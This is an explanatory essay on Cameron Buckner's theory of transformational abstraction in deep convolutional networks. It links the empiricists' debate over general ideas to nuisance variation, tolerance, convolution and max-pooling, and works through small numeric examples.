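# Cameron Buckner's account of abstraction in deep convolutional networks

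## General ideas and the empiricists' problem of abstraction

In 2018 the philosopher Cameron Buckner gave the name "transformational abstraction" to one way of getting from particular examples to general categories, in which a system converts the examples, step by step, into formats where irrelevant differences between them matter less and less. He argued that deep convolutional networks, the many-layered artificial neural networks that engineers use to recognise objects in photographs, work this way, and that their success helps with a much older puzzle about abstraction. Empiricists, who trace knowledge back to sensory experience, have long held that the mind reaches its general ideas by abstraction from particular experiences, but their opponents have complained that no empiricist ever explained how abstraction works.

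Buckner set out the account in *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), a paper in the philosophy journal *Synthese*. Most chapters of his book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (Oxford University Press) pair one mental faculty with one empiricist philosopher. Chapter 3, which pairs perception with John Locke, develops the 2018 account at greater length.

### The general idea of a triangle

Every triangle that anyone has seen or drawn has had a particular size and particular angles. Yet a person who has met only such triangles can learn facts about all triangles, for instance that their angles add up to two right angles. The British empiricists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries asked how people get from particular figures to this general knowledge. They framed the question in terms of "ideas", by which they meant, roughly, whatever is before the mind when someone thinks. Two more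 neutral terms apply to both minds and machines. An exemplar is a particular instance of a category, such as one triangle on one page. A category representation is whatever inner state lets a mind or a network treat different exemplars as members of one kind.

Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that the mind forms general ideas by leaving out details. On his account, a child's first ideas are of particular people, such as the nurse and the mother. Later the child notices that many other things resemble these people, and forms the general idea of man by dropping what is peculiar to each and keeping what they have in common. The child can then form the idea of an animal by leaving out more, keeping only a body, life, sense and the power of spontaneous motion.

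Late in the same book, Locke's account runs into a problem with the general idea of a triangle. He wrote that this idea takes some "pains and skill" to form because it must be neither oblique nor right-angled, and neither equilateral, isosceles nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once". He added that such an idea is imperfect and cannot exist, since it combines parts of inconsistent ideas.

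The word "none" fits the account of abstraction as leaving things out, but "all" does not, because it seems to put a right angle and an obtuse angle into one idea. Even "none" is harder to make sense of here than it was with Peter and James. A child can ignore Peter's hat and still have a complete man in mind, but nobody can take away the size of a triangle's angles and keep the angles, because an angle has to have some size. Two triangles differ in how each has the features that make it a triangle.

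George Berkeley quoted the passage in *A treatise concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) and asked his readers to look in their own minds for any idea that matched it. He could find none in his. Any hand or eye he imagined had some particular shape and colour, and any man he imagined was tall, short or middle-sized. He then used Locke's remark about pains and skill against him. If forming general ideas takes so much labour, people must do the work at some point in their lives. Adults are not conscious of doing it, so it must happen in childhood, but Berkeley found it hard to imagine that two children cannot chatter about their sugar-plums and rattles until they have "tacked together numberless inconsistencies".

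Tillas (2014), in *How Do Ideas Become General in their Signification?*, points out that Berkeley's attack on Locke's general idea of a triangle assumes that ideas are like pictures. A more charitable reading of Locke is that the idea is itself neither isosceles nor equilateral nor scalene but can represent triangles of all three kinds, which involves no contradiction. Tillas doubts that this reading saves Locke's account, because Locke also thought of ideas as images, and any image of a triangle has to be of one kind or another. Harris (1988), in *Locke's Triangles*, does not defend the passage but argues that commentators have widely misread it as a silly flourish. On his reading, it is the one place where Locke noticed what his views about simple ideas implied for his doctrine of abstraction. Harris also notes that Henry Lee had largely anticipated Berkeley's criticism in 1702.

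### One triangle standing for all

Berkeley accepted that people have general ideas but denied that they have abstract ones. He held that a particular idea becomes general when someone uses it to stand for all other particular ideas of the same sort. For example, a geometer showing how to cut a line in two might draw a black line an inch long. This line is particular, but what the geometer proves about it holds for every line, because it stands for every line in the proof.

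Berkeley considered how someone who proves that the angles of an isosceles right-angled triangle add up to two right angles can be entitled to believe the same of triangles with no right angle and no equal sides. He replied that the proof never mentions the right angle or the equality of the sides, so it would still work if either were different. He even allowed that someone can treat a drawn triangle "merely as triangular" and ignore the sizes of its angles. Berkeley accepted that this is a kind of abstraction, but it is a matter of attention and does not require an image of a triangle with no particular angles.

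George Berkeley had claimed that general ideas are particular ideas attached to a general term. David Hume, in "Of abstract ideas" in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), called this one of the most valuable discoveries of recent years and set out to put it beyond doubt. He argued first that every idea must be determinate. The precise length of a line is not distinct from the line, so the mind cannot separate the two. Whatever appears to the senses has a definite degree of each quality, and ideas are copies of what appears to the senses. Hume added that everything in nature is individual. Since a triangle with no precise proportion of sides and angles would be absurd in reality, he concluded that the idea of one is absurd too.

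Hume then supplied what Berkeley had mostly left out, a psychological account of how a particular idea comes to represent many things. People notice a resemblance among several objects and give them all the same name. Afterwards the name calls up the idea of one of these objects, together with a habit of calling up others when needed. Suppose someone hears "triangle", pictures an equilateral one, and asserts that the three angles of a triangle are equal to each other, which is true of the triangle pictured. The scalene and isosceles triangles that the person had overlooked then "immediately crowd in upon us", Hume wrote, and the person sees the mistake. The generality comes from the habit rather than the picture. The same image of an equilateral triangle an inch high can therefore be used in talking of figures, regular figures, triangles or equilateral triangles, because each word calls up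 a different habit.

Hume acknowledged that the counterexample sometimes does not come to mind, and he named this as a frequent source of false reasoning, above all with complicated ideas. To explain why the right examples usually do come, he offered analogies, such as the way one word can bring back a whole poem learned by heart, and he said that resemblance must make the recall easier. But he wrote that the imagination presents its ideas at the very instant they become useful, as if by "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", which is most perfect in the greatest geniuses and which no effort of human understanding can explain.

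### Buckner's two problems

The title *Empiricism without Magic* is a response to that sentence. Buckner takes two problems from the dispute between Locke, Berkeley and Hume, but he does not aim to find the best reading of each philosopher on his own terms.

Problem 1, which comes from Locke's example of the triangle, is how someone can form a representation of a whole category when we experience only particular exemplars, whose properties conflict. On Buckner's view, Locke was right that the representation has to cover both right-angled and obtuse triangles, but he had no coherent account of how it could. Problem 2, which comes from the alternative in Berkeley and Hume, is how the mind produces suitable exemplars of a category to stand for it in reasoning.

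Berkeley might answer Problem 2 by saying that anyone can check whether a proof mentions the right angle, but this works better for a written proof with explicit steps than for other reasoning. Buckner questions whether reasoners can be sure they considered only the relevant aspects of a figure, and whether they can know that the figures they considered were varied enough to represent the class. His extreme case, Euclidean geometry, shows that explicit definitions do not guarantee a good sample. For centuries, people working from explicit definitions took it as necessarily true that parallel lines never meet, but the exemplars they could think of did not include the arrangements that Bernhard Riemann later described.

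A definition is even less help to a system that has only raw sensory input. Buckner follows the philosopher W. V. Quine in starting from the stimulation of sensory receptors, and a computer that receives only the colour values of pixels is in a similar position. Such a system cannot use the definition "a triangle is a figure with three straight sides", because it does not yet have an idea of a line, and lines themselves vary endlessly in position, length and orientation.

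Buckner notes that small three-layer networks have learned to sort triangles accurately, so he moves on to chairs, a harder case. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks complained that no computer vision program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images, and that programmers did the abstraction themselves and left the machine little to do but search. A chair looks rather different from the front than from above, and an armchair shares few visible parts with a bar stool. People also have no agreed definition of a chair.

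### Four approaches to abstraction

The dispute about triangles involves more than one notion of abstraction. Buckner distinguishes four approaches to abstraction, three with labels taken from the philosopher Christopher Gauker and one he adds himself. Each handles part of the two problems.

Abstraction-as-subtraction is Locke's method of forming a general idea by leaving out details. Someone who has seen chalk and snow, for example, drops the ways they differ and keeps the whiteness. The method moves from exemplars to category, as Problem 1 requires, but it does not explain how the mind knows what to drop. Tillas also objects that the method may be circular, because the mind seems to need the idea of white already in order to pick out chalk and snow for comparison.

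Abstraction-as-composition builds the general idea out of simpler ones. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou suggested that three line detectors, joined in the right spatial arrangement to three corner detectors, could represent a triangle in general. This representation is not contradictory, because the detectors specify no lengths or angles. Buckner's reservation is that the detectors must already respond to lines of any length and corners in any place, which is the hard part of the problem. He mentions abstraction-as-composition only in passing because he holds that older and shallower networks can compose features just as well, so composition cannot explain what is special about deep networks.

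Gauker calls the view of Berkeley and Hume abstraction-as-representation. The clearest case of it is the geometer's inch-long black line. The view doesn't require the mind to form peculiar images, and it describes fairly well what people do when they reason with a diagram, but it faces Problem 2.

Buckner adds abstraction-as-invariance, a notion from mathematics and logic. An abstract property, in this sense, is one that stays the same under every change of a certain type. The number of coins on a table is the same in whatever order someone counts them, and this is a large part of what makes number so abstract. Similarly, some properties of a geometric figure remain when it is shifted, rotated or enlarged. The definition is clear where it applies, but it does not explain how anyone learns to detect an abstract property. It also does not fit everyday categories such as chairs. Buckner accepts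 the arguments of psychologists such as Eleanor Rosch that membership in these categories is a matter of degree, and he agrees with Ludwig Wittgenstein that their members resemble one another as family members do, with no one feature common to them all. His own proposal therefore begins with a graded version of invariance.

### What Buckner means by empiricism

To many readers "empiricism" suggests the blank slate, a mind that starts with nothing and receives everything from experience. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and a prominent critic of deep learning, has put this into a formula:

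cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for the mind's algorithms, r for its formats of representation, k for its innate knowledge and e for its experience. On Marcus's reading, an empiricist sets r and k to zero, keeps a as small as possible and leaves the rest to e.

Buckner thinks that almost nobody has held that the mind starts with no innate resources at all. A mind with no capacity for perception, memory, attention or association would learn nothing from any amount of experience. In the first chapter of *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) argues that Locke's slate was blank only in content. Locke denied innate ideas but took for granted that people are born able to remember, compare and combine the ideas they acquire. Buckner calls this position "origin empiricism" because it concerns where ideas come from and allows innate machinery for handling them.

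Buckner holds that nativists and empiricists now disagree about what kind of machinery is innate. He follows Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis, philosophers who favour nativism, in distinguishing domain-specific from domain-general systems. A domain-specific system responds to a narrow range of inputs, like a frog's reflex that only flies trigger and that only darts the tongue. A domain-general system, such as a memory that can store any experience, works on any input. Nativists expect the mind to need many specialised systems or innate concepts, and Laurence and Margolis's candidates include tools, kinship, disease and number. Empiricists expect a few domain-general systems to account for most of what the mind can do. Buckner's empiricism is the claim that category representations come mostly from domain-general learning.

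The word "mostly" makes the claim a matter of degree, so no single experiment will settle it. Buckner grants that the moderate positions on either side are now so close that one referee could call "slightly nativist" what another would call "mostly empiricist". The claim still has content, because if one set of learning procedures, with no built-in notion of a chair or a face, can learn to recognise both, then a nativist who said that each needs its own innate equipment has to explain that success.

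Buckner revises Hume's Copy Principle, which held that all simple ideas first arise from sensory impressions and copy them. His replacement, the Transformation Principle, holds that simple concepts first arise from systematic, domain-general transformations of those impressions. The mind may therefore rework sensory input as well as store it, which gives empiricists more resources for explaining abstraction than copying does.

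In the 2018 paper, Buckner claims only that a network has category representations, which can be subjective and can differ from one system to the next. He does not try to show that it has concepts in the sense used in the tradition of the logician Gottlob Frege, where concepts are shared between people and there are objective standards for applying them correctly.

### Neural networks in outline

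An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function built from many small ones, called units. A unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, for example one that turns every negative sum into zero. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is one more adjustable number. The units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, which for a photograph is the intensity of red, green and blue at each pixel, and every later layer typically takes the outputs of the layer before it. The networks philosophers discussed in the 1980s and 1990s had one to three layers. Deep networks have more, and by 2018 some had about 250.

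An image classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed set of categories. Its last layer usually has one unit for each category, and the network's answer is the category whose unit gives the highest number. The weights start at more or less random values, so the first answers are useless. To train the network, engineers feed in an image whose category they know, measure how far the output is from the right answer, and calculate whether a small increase in each weight would make the error larger or smaller. They usually do this by backpropagation, which works from the last layer back to the first. They then shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat the procedure with a great many images. No one gives the network a definition of a chair. One standard collection, PASCAL VOC 2012, has 11,530 images for training and validation and 20 categories of object.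 Buckner reports that chairs were the hardest of these categories to recognise, with deep convolutional networks reaching accuracy rates of 50 to 70 per cent by 2018.

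## Transformational abstraction and its definition

Chairs are hard for computers to recognize partly because two photographs of one chair can differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of two different things. Buckner gives the example of a cat seen from the front, which may be closer in raw appearance to a dog seen from the front than to a cat seen from behind. Both front views show eyes, ears and a muzzle in roughly the same places, while the rear view shows a back and a tail. A system that sorts cats from dogs has to treat the two cat views as more alike than the two front views.

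Nuisance variation is computer vision researchers' term for differences between inputs that do not matter to the classification at hand. Common examples are position, size, viewing angle and lighting in images, and pitch, tone and duration in sound. Buckner stresses that the same few nuisances affect almost every category, so what a system learns about handling viewing angle in cats may also help it recognise chairs. *A Probabilistic Framework for Deep Learning* (2016), on which he draws, models each image as jointly produced by a category and nuisance variables such as pose. Recognising the object then means inferring only the category from the image.

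Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, define a nuisance strictly as any variable that affects the input but carries no information about the right answer. Everyday nuisances seldom meet this standard. Most chairs stand indoors, so indoor lighting is weak evidence that a photograph shows a chair. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) uses a looser test. Ripe apples tend to be red, so an inner state that tracks ripeness will tend to vary with colour as well. By this test, the state is still invariant to colour if colour makes no further difference to it among equally ripe apples.

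### Similarity space and tangled categories

In a similarity space, each input is a point and the distance between points represents how dissimilar the inputs are. The simplest such space for images has one dimension per pixel, so a grey image of 120 by 120 pixels is a point in a space of 14,400 dimensions. As a face turns, its image changes gradually and the point moves along a curve. All the images that one face could produce as its pose, position and size change form a continuous surface. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) call this surface the object's manifold.

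Buckner applies the idea to whole categories. A category manifold is the region of a similarity space that the exemplars of one category occupy. This goes somewhat beyond the case of a single face. The images of an armchair as it turns form one connected surface, but no such transformation turns an armchair into a bar stool, so the chair manifold may start out as many separate patches.

Classifying means dividing up the space. Two categories are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them, meaning a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a "hyperplane" in more. Flat boundaries matter because they take little computation. A single unit can draw one by comparing a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold.

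A transformation can make categories linearly separable when they were not before. Suppose each input is one number. Category A covers the numbers from −1 to 1, and category B covers those from −3 to −2 and from 2 to 3. No single cut-off divides A from B, because B lies on both sides of A. If a system replaces each number with its absolute value, A runs from 0 to 1 and B from 2 to 3, and a cut-off at 1.5 divides them. The transformation has discarded the sign, which is a nuisance variable in this task. It has also brought −2.5 and 2.5 together, although each was closer to A than to the other.

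Real images are much harder to separate. DiCarlo and Cox generated pictures of two faces, Joe and Sam, with mild changes of pose, position, size and lighting, and found the two manifolds thoroughly intertwined in pixel space. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, compare such manifolds to sheets of paper crumpled together into a ball. The sheets remain separate, and each point lies on one or the other, so the image already contains the information needed to tell Joe from Sam, but in a form that a flat boundary cannot use. Later stages of processing add no information but unfold the sheets step by step until a flat boundary fits between them. DiCarlo and Cox allow one exception. When something hides most of an object, two different objects can produce the same image, and then the sheets touch.

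Weighted sums alone cannot do the unfolding, because any flat boundary that works after a weighted sum corresponds to one that would have worked before it. Some step has to bend or fold the space, as the absolute value did. Deep convolutional networks do this by combining convolution, nonlinear functions and pooling.

For Buckner, the unfolding only needs to make triangles more similar to one another than to members of rival categories, such as a square with the same side length and tilt. A suitable series of stretches, rotations and shears could turn any triangle into any other, but classification does not require triangles to become indistinguishable.

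### The definition

Buckner defines one format as more abstract than another, for a given range of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the nuisance variation a system must overcome to do those tasks well. Tolerance is the graded form of invariance. The less a representation changes when the input varies in some way, the more tolerant it is of that variation. Each step of transformational abstraction should yield a more abstract format than the last.

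Buckner calls the definition precise, graded and multi-dimensional, but he gives no formula. One way to write it uses distances. Let f(x) be the vector that stands for input x in format f, for example the activity of one layer of a network. Let n(x) be the same input after a nuisance change n, such as a rotation, and let z be an exemplar of a different category. Then

Rₙ(f) = average distance from f(x) to f(n(x)) ÷ average distance from f(x) to f(z)

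A small R means high tolerance, and format f is more abstract than format g if Rₙ(f) is smaller than Rₙ(g) for the nuisances that matter. R is a ratio because halving every number in a layer would halve every distance without making cats any easier to tell from dogs. Each nuisance has its own R, so the definition is multi-dimensional. One format can have a smaller R than another for position but a larger R for pose, and Buckner gives no rule for ranking the two in that case.

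Tolerance can be measured in ways other than distance, and DiCarlo and Cox's simulations show why the choice matters. In one simulation, the brain cells' responses to each face did not change with pose. Every view of Joe then fell on a single point, which separated him from Sam but lost the information about which way he was facing. In another, the cells had only limited tolerance. Each face then occupied a flat sheet with its poses laid out in order, and a flat boundary could still separate the sheets. On such a sheet, two views of Joe can be further apart than Joe and Sam in the same pose, so R need not be small. The boundary still works because a change of pose moves the point alongside it, not across it. Buckner asks both that exemplars of a category become nearby points and that categories become linearly separable, but the second can happen without the first.

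Tolerance differs from several neighbouring notions:

- **Exact invariance** requires f(n(x)) = f(x), so that the nuisance makes no difference at all. It is the limiting case of tolerance, with R equal to zero.
- **Equivariance** means that the representation changes in step with the input. A list of the coordinates of a triangle's corners is equivariant to shifts: if the triangle moves two centimetres to the right, every horizontal coordinate goes up by two. The list follows the change faithfully and is no more tolerant than before.
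- **Averaging into a prototype** produces one typical member and leaves the space as it was. In the example with numbers, the average of category B is 0, which lies in the middle of category A. Averaging the angles of many triangles, with the corners in no particular order, gives 60 degrees for each. That is an equilateral triangle, just the sort of particular figure that Berkeley said people always end up with.
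- **Composition** builds a representation out of parts, and it can occur without tolerance. A template made of three strokes at fixed places is composed of lines but misses a triangle drawn slightly to the left. The absolute-value step was the opposite case, since it gained tolerance without combining any parts.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use "abstraction" in a different sense, which comes from neuroscience. They take the difference between the average representations of red squares and red circles, then do the same for blue squares and blue circles. The representation of shape is abstract to the extent that these two differences point in the same direction, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 allows a readout trained only on red shapes to transfer to blue ones. Changing the colour may still move the representation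 a long way, so a representation can be perfectly abstract by this measure and have little tolerance for colour, if tolerance means that a change of colour moves the representation only a small distance.

### A region in place of an image

Problem 1 was how anyone can form a representation of a whole category from exemplars whose properties conflict. On Buckner's proposal, the general idea of a triangle is something like a region of a transformed similarity space. Right-angled and obtuse triangles are different points in the region, and the region itself has no angles, so nothing is both right-angled and obtuse. This makes sense of Locke's phrase "all and none of these at once", since the region includes every kind of triangle but is not itself a triangle.

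Berkeley searched his own mind for the abstract idea Locke described and did not find it. Buckner replies that introspection cannot reach the transformations or the regions they create, because they belong to processing below the level of awareness. He suggests that the closest anyone can come to picturing such a region is a painting like Picasso's *L'Aficionado* (1912), which scatters motifs from bullfighting across the canvas and resembles no particular bullfighting fan. The comparison is loose because a region, unlike a painting, is not an image.

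Treating the general idea of a triangle as a region removes the contradiction but does not explain how the idea is learned. Triangles already occupy a region of pixel space, however crumpled, and nobody acquires the general idea from that alone. The transformation makes the region usable. If learning has brought familiar triangles together and separated them from squares, a new triangle should fall among the familiar ones. A limited number of particular triangles can therefore yield a representation that covers new ones.

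One objection is that the system never encounters the whole region. Each triangle it sees gives one point, and the rest of the region consists only of points where other triangles would land. The network itself contains a set of weights that would put them there. Buckner can accept this because he claims only that networks have category representations, and weights that lead a network to treat different triangles alike are enough for that. This reply brings his version of Locke close to Hume, who located the generality of an idea in a habit rather than a picture. It also gives up the assumption, which Locke seems to have shared, that ideas are images. Buckner therefore presents the theory as one that Locke may have been struggling to express without the necessary mathematics.

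### A function that ignores its input

A function that gives every input the same output, f(x) = c, is unaffected by changes of position, size or pose, so it is more tolerant of nuisance variation than any trained network. It is also useless, because it gives cats and dogs the same output. Taken literally, Buckner's wording makes this function as abstract as a format can be. The phrase about succeeding at the tasks specifies which variation matters, but it does not require the format itself to support success.

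Researchers on invariance have ruled out this case. Achille and Soatto require a representation to be "sufficient", meaning it keeps all the information the input contained about the right answer, and a constant representation keeps none. They prove that the sufficient representations least sensitive to irrelevant variation are those that keep the least information about the input. *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning* (2015) sets a different condition: two inputs may share a representation only if one is a transformation of the other. That is too strict for chairs, because an armchair and a bar stool should have similar representations although no shift or rotation turns one into the other.

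Buckner clearly intends some condition of this kind, since he describes networks as preserving and accentuating task-relevant features while controlling for nuisances. The ratio R has the condition built in, because both of its distances are zero for a constant function, which leaves R undefined. Abstraction for a task therefore requires both preserving relevant features and controlling for nuisances, and these aims can conflict. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) shows that accuracy and invariance cannot always both reach their best values. For example, when lighting is the nuisance, a format that registers perfectly whether a chair is present also carries a little information about whether the scene is indoors.

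The constant function also affects what can count as evidence of abstraction. In a simple chain of layers, each layer computes its output only from the layer before. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* points out that sensitivity, measured as information about a feature such as an object's position, can therefore only stay the same or fall from early to later stages. This is true even of a network with random weights, so a loss of information about nuisances is a sign of abstraction only if the categories also become easier to separate.

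### Sixes and nines

Rotation is a nuisance for a system that has to tell 6s from 1s, but it matters for one that has to tell 6s from 9s, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. Pal, Boddeti and Savvides (2017), in *Emergence of Selective Invariance in Hierarchical Feed Forward Networks*, use 6 and 9 to argue that a classifier needs tolerance over a chosen range, ignoring tilts of up to about 90 degrees in either direction and responding to larger ones.

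Lee, Hwang and Shin (2019), in *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations*, measured the harm from too much tolerance to rotation. A linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of handwritten digits made 0.2 per cent errors on upright 6s and 9s. When they added copies of each digit turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees under the original label, which forced the classifier to treat all four orientations alike, the error rose to 13 per cent. When they gave each combination of digit and rotation its own label, the error was 1.1 per cent. The classifier could still distinguish 1s from 9s after rotation, so the harm depended on which digits it had to tell apart. *Rotation and Translation Invariant Representation Learning with Implicit Neural Representations* (2023) reports a similar effect in a system designed to ignore rotation, which grouped digits without labels. It did badly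 on 6s and 9s, and its accuracy rose significantly once the researchers removed the 9s.

The same conflict occurs with photographs. *Why Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?* (Ericsson and Gouk, 2021) describes training copies of one network to give similar representations to altered versions of the same image. One copy was trained on spatial alterations, such as cropping and flipping, and another on changes in appearance, such as colour and blur. The researchers then compared each network's representations of test images before and after various changes, using a score on which 1 means the two representations point in the same direction. After rotation, the spatially trained network scored 0.70 and the other 0.09. After a change of hue, they scored 0.42 and 0.99. The spatially trained network was better at estimating an object's colour, while the other was better at estimating its pose. Which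 network is more abstract therefore depends on the tasks specified.

Buckner's definition is relative in this way, but the phrase "range of tasks" needs some care. Suppose that a range includes both telling 6s from 1s and telling 6s from 9s. A system must overcome rotation for the first task, so a format that ignored rotation would seem more abstract, but it would fail at the second. The definition works better if a nuisance for a range of tasks is a difference that matters to none of them. On this reading, a wider range leaves fewer nuisances, and a system that uses vision for everything can ignore very little. It would do better to keep identity and pose separately readable, as on DiCarlo and Cox's flat sheets. Ericsson and Gouk got a comparable result by combining the features of their two networks. The combined features did well on all the tasks they tried.

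### A network trained on random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with random ones. Inception, a standard convolutional network, still learned to give every training photograph its assigned label. It classified 9.78 per cent of new photographs correctly, about what guessing would achieve. When trained the same way on the true labels, it again fitted the training set perfectly, but classified 85.75 per cent of new photographs correctly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2 per cent of a million random labels across a thousand categories.

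A network that memorises arbitrarily assigned labels poses a problem for the definition. If a frog, a truck and a ship share a label, the network's last layers must put them on the same side of a boundary. The differences between them are irrelevant to the label, so these differences look like nuisance variation that the network has overcome. Yet the three have nothing in common for an abstract representation to capture.

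The problem arises from treating a finite list of labelled photographs as a classification task. Nuisance variation is variation among members of a category, including those the system has not been shown. A category defined by random labels has no members beyond the list, because there is no fact about which random label a new photograph should have. If a task must cover new exemplars, and the averages in R are taken over them, the memorising network gets no credit for abstraction.

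In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) trained several networks on photographs after shuffling a fraction of the labels, and measured how easily flat boundaries could separate the categories in each layer. Early in training, a network put many of the mislabelled photographs into their true category, despite the labels it was learning from. By the end of training, its late layers had grouped these photographs by their random labels. The early layers had partly untangled the true categories, and the late layers had tangled them up again. Relative to the true categories, the late layers were therefore less abstract than some of the layers before them.

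A network trained on random labels can still learn something useful for other tasks. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments that trained networks on random labels, then retrained them on different photographs with real labels. The initial training sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and the paper attributes the harm to later layers that had become too specialised.

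Buckner credits transformational abstraction with helping deep convolutional networks avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. Zhang and colleagues showed that the architecture does not guarantee this. The same network, trained the same way, memorised labels that followed no pattern in the photographs and generalised from labels that did, so what it came to abstract depended on the labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that networks with far more adjustable weights than training examples can fit their data perfectly and also do well on new data.

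## Convolution, pooling and depth

Deep convolutional networks repeat a short cycle. A convolution compares every small patch of the input with a learned pattern, a threshold discards weak matches, and pooling replaces each group of neighbouring matches with a single value. The output of one cycle is the input to the next, and a simple classifier at the end assigns a category. Buckner says depth, convolution and pooling distinguish these networks from the shallow ones of the 1980s and 1990s, which usually had only one type of unit. He credits the deep networks' success to how the three features work together.

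### Filter, threshold and maximum

A filter is a small grid of weights, for example three by three. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. It then does the same, with the same weights, for every other patch. If I is the image, K the filter and b an adjustable number called the bias, the result at row i and column j is

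S(i, j) = b + Σₘ Σₙ I(i + m, j + n) K(m, n)

where m and n run over the rows and columns of the filter, starting from zero. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the image contains the filter's pattern. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in a textbook chapter called *Convolutional Networks*, point out that mathematicians call this operation cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the filter first. The difference has no effect on a network, since training would simply produce a flipped filter.

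A layer usually applies many filters in parallel and so produces many maps. A filter in the next layer applies a separate set of weights to each of these maps and adds up the results, so it can respond to a combination of patterns.

The threshold usually takes the form of a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

Z(i, j) = max(0, S(i, j))

When the bias is negative, a patch has to match the filter fairly well before any signal passes to the next stage. This thresholding also adds nonlinearity, which a series of convolutions cannot produce alone, according to lecture notes from the University of Toronto.

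Max-pooling then takes a window of the map, W, and passes on only the largest value in it:

P = max of Z(i, j) over all positions (i, j) in W

### Three bars

A small example shows what each step contributes. Images A, B and C are each four by four pixels. A and B each contain a vertical bar, and C contains a horizontal one.

```
A            B            C
■ □ □ □      □ □ ■ □      ■ ■ ■ ■
■ □ □ □      □ □ ■ □      □ □ □ □
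■ □ □ □      □ □ ■ □      □ □ □ □
■ □ □ □      □ □ ■ □      □ □ □ □
```

Suppose the task is to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones, so that position is a nuisance. A and B belong to the same category but differ in eight pixels. A and C differ in only six, because both include the top left corner. A system that compared raw pixels would therefore group A with C. With the number of differing pixels as the distance, the ratio R from the definition of abstraction is 8 ÷ 6, or about 1.33, which means that moving the bar changes the image more than changing its category does.

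Now apply two filters of two pixels each, with both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1. With black pixels counted as 1 and white ones as 0, the vertical and horizontal filters give

V(i, j) = max(0, I(i, j) + I(i + 1, j) − 1)

H(i, j) = max(0, I(i, j) + I(i, j + 1) − 1)

Each formula gives 1 if both pixels are black and 0 otherwise. The vertical map has three 1s in its first column for A and three 1s in its third column for B. For C it contains only 0s, because no black pixel in C has another below it. The horizontal map is all 0s for A and B and has three 1s in its top row for C.

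At this stage the network has gained little tolerance. The maps for A and B differ in six places, and so do the maps for A and C, so R has only dropped to 1. This is because convolution is equivariant to shifts, so when the bar moves two columns to the right, the 1s in the map do too.

Taking the maximum over each whole map leaves two numbers per image, the vertical map's maximum followed by the horizontal map's. A and B both become (1, 0), and C becomes (0, 1). R is now zero, and a single unit can separate the categories by checking which number is larger.

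The bias and the ReLU together act as a threshold, so an image with one black pixel scores 0 on both filters. Without them it would score 1 on both, as if it contained half of each kind of bar.

### What the maximum leaves out

In the example, a filter works like a logical "and", since both of its pixels must be black. The maximum works like an "or", since it is 1 if a vertical pair occurs at any position. Buckner sees the same division of labour in the networks, where linear filters detect a feature in each of its presentations and pooling signals that the feature occurred without recording which presentation it was. He argues that the classical empiricists never named a mechanism for leaving out irrelevant details, and that max-pooling provides one.

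The proposal avoids one difficulty with Locke's version. Locke's child has to know which details of Peter and James to drop, and Tillas objected that choosing them seems to require the general idea already. A max-pooling unit can ignore the position of a vertical bar without having the idea of one, because it takes the largest value in its window whatever the filter below it responds to. It replaces a set of alternatives with one value that covers them all, which comes close to Locke's "all and none of these at once". It therefore doesn't have to remove the position from an image and keep the rest, which would be as hard as removing the size of an angle.

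The example also shows how much other information is lost. An image with just two stacked black pixels becomes (1, 0), like a whole bar, so the result shows only that a vertical pair occurs somewhere. An image with two vertical bars in columns 1 and 3 also gives (1, 0). If an image has both a vertical and a horizontal stroke, the result is (1, 1) whether the strokes meet in a corner or lie at opposite ends of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise note that to detect a corner, a network has to preserve the positions of the two edges well enough to test whether they meet. For a face, it only has to detect an eye on each side, without locating either to the exact pixel.

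Real networks therefore usually pool over small windows. Suppose a network pools the vertical map from the example separately over its left and right halves. The table shows the result for a vertical bar in each of the four columns.

| Column of the bar | One row of the vertical map | Maximum over left and right halves | Maximum over the whole map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
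| 3 | 0 0 1 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |

A shift of one column always changes the map but never changes the maximum over the whole map. With a separate maximum for each half, shifts from column 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 change neither number, but a shift from 2 to 3 changes both. A and B, in columns 1 and 3, therefore have different representations again. Tolerance to shifts is a matter of degree, and it can fail abruptly at the edge of a window.

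Overlapping windows make the break less abrupt. In an example from Goodfellow and colleagues, the filter responses in a row are 0.1, 1, 0.2, 0.1. Each pooling unit takes the maximum over three neighbouring positions, which gives 1, 1, 1, 0.2. When the input moves one pixel to the right, the responses become 0.3, 0.1, 1, 0.2 and the pooled values become 0.3, 1, 1, 1, so all four responses change but only two of the pooled values do.

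### Position and orientation

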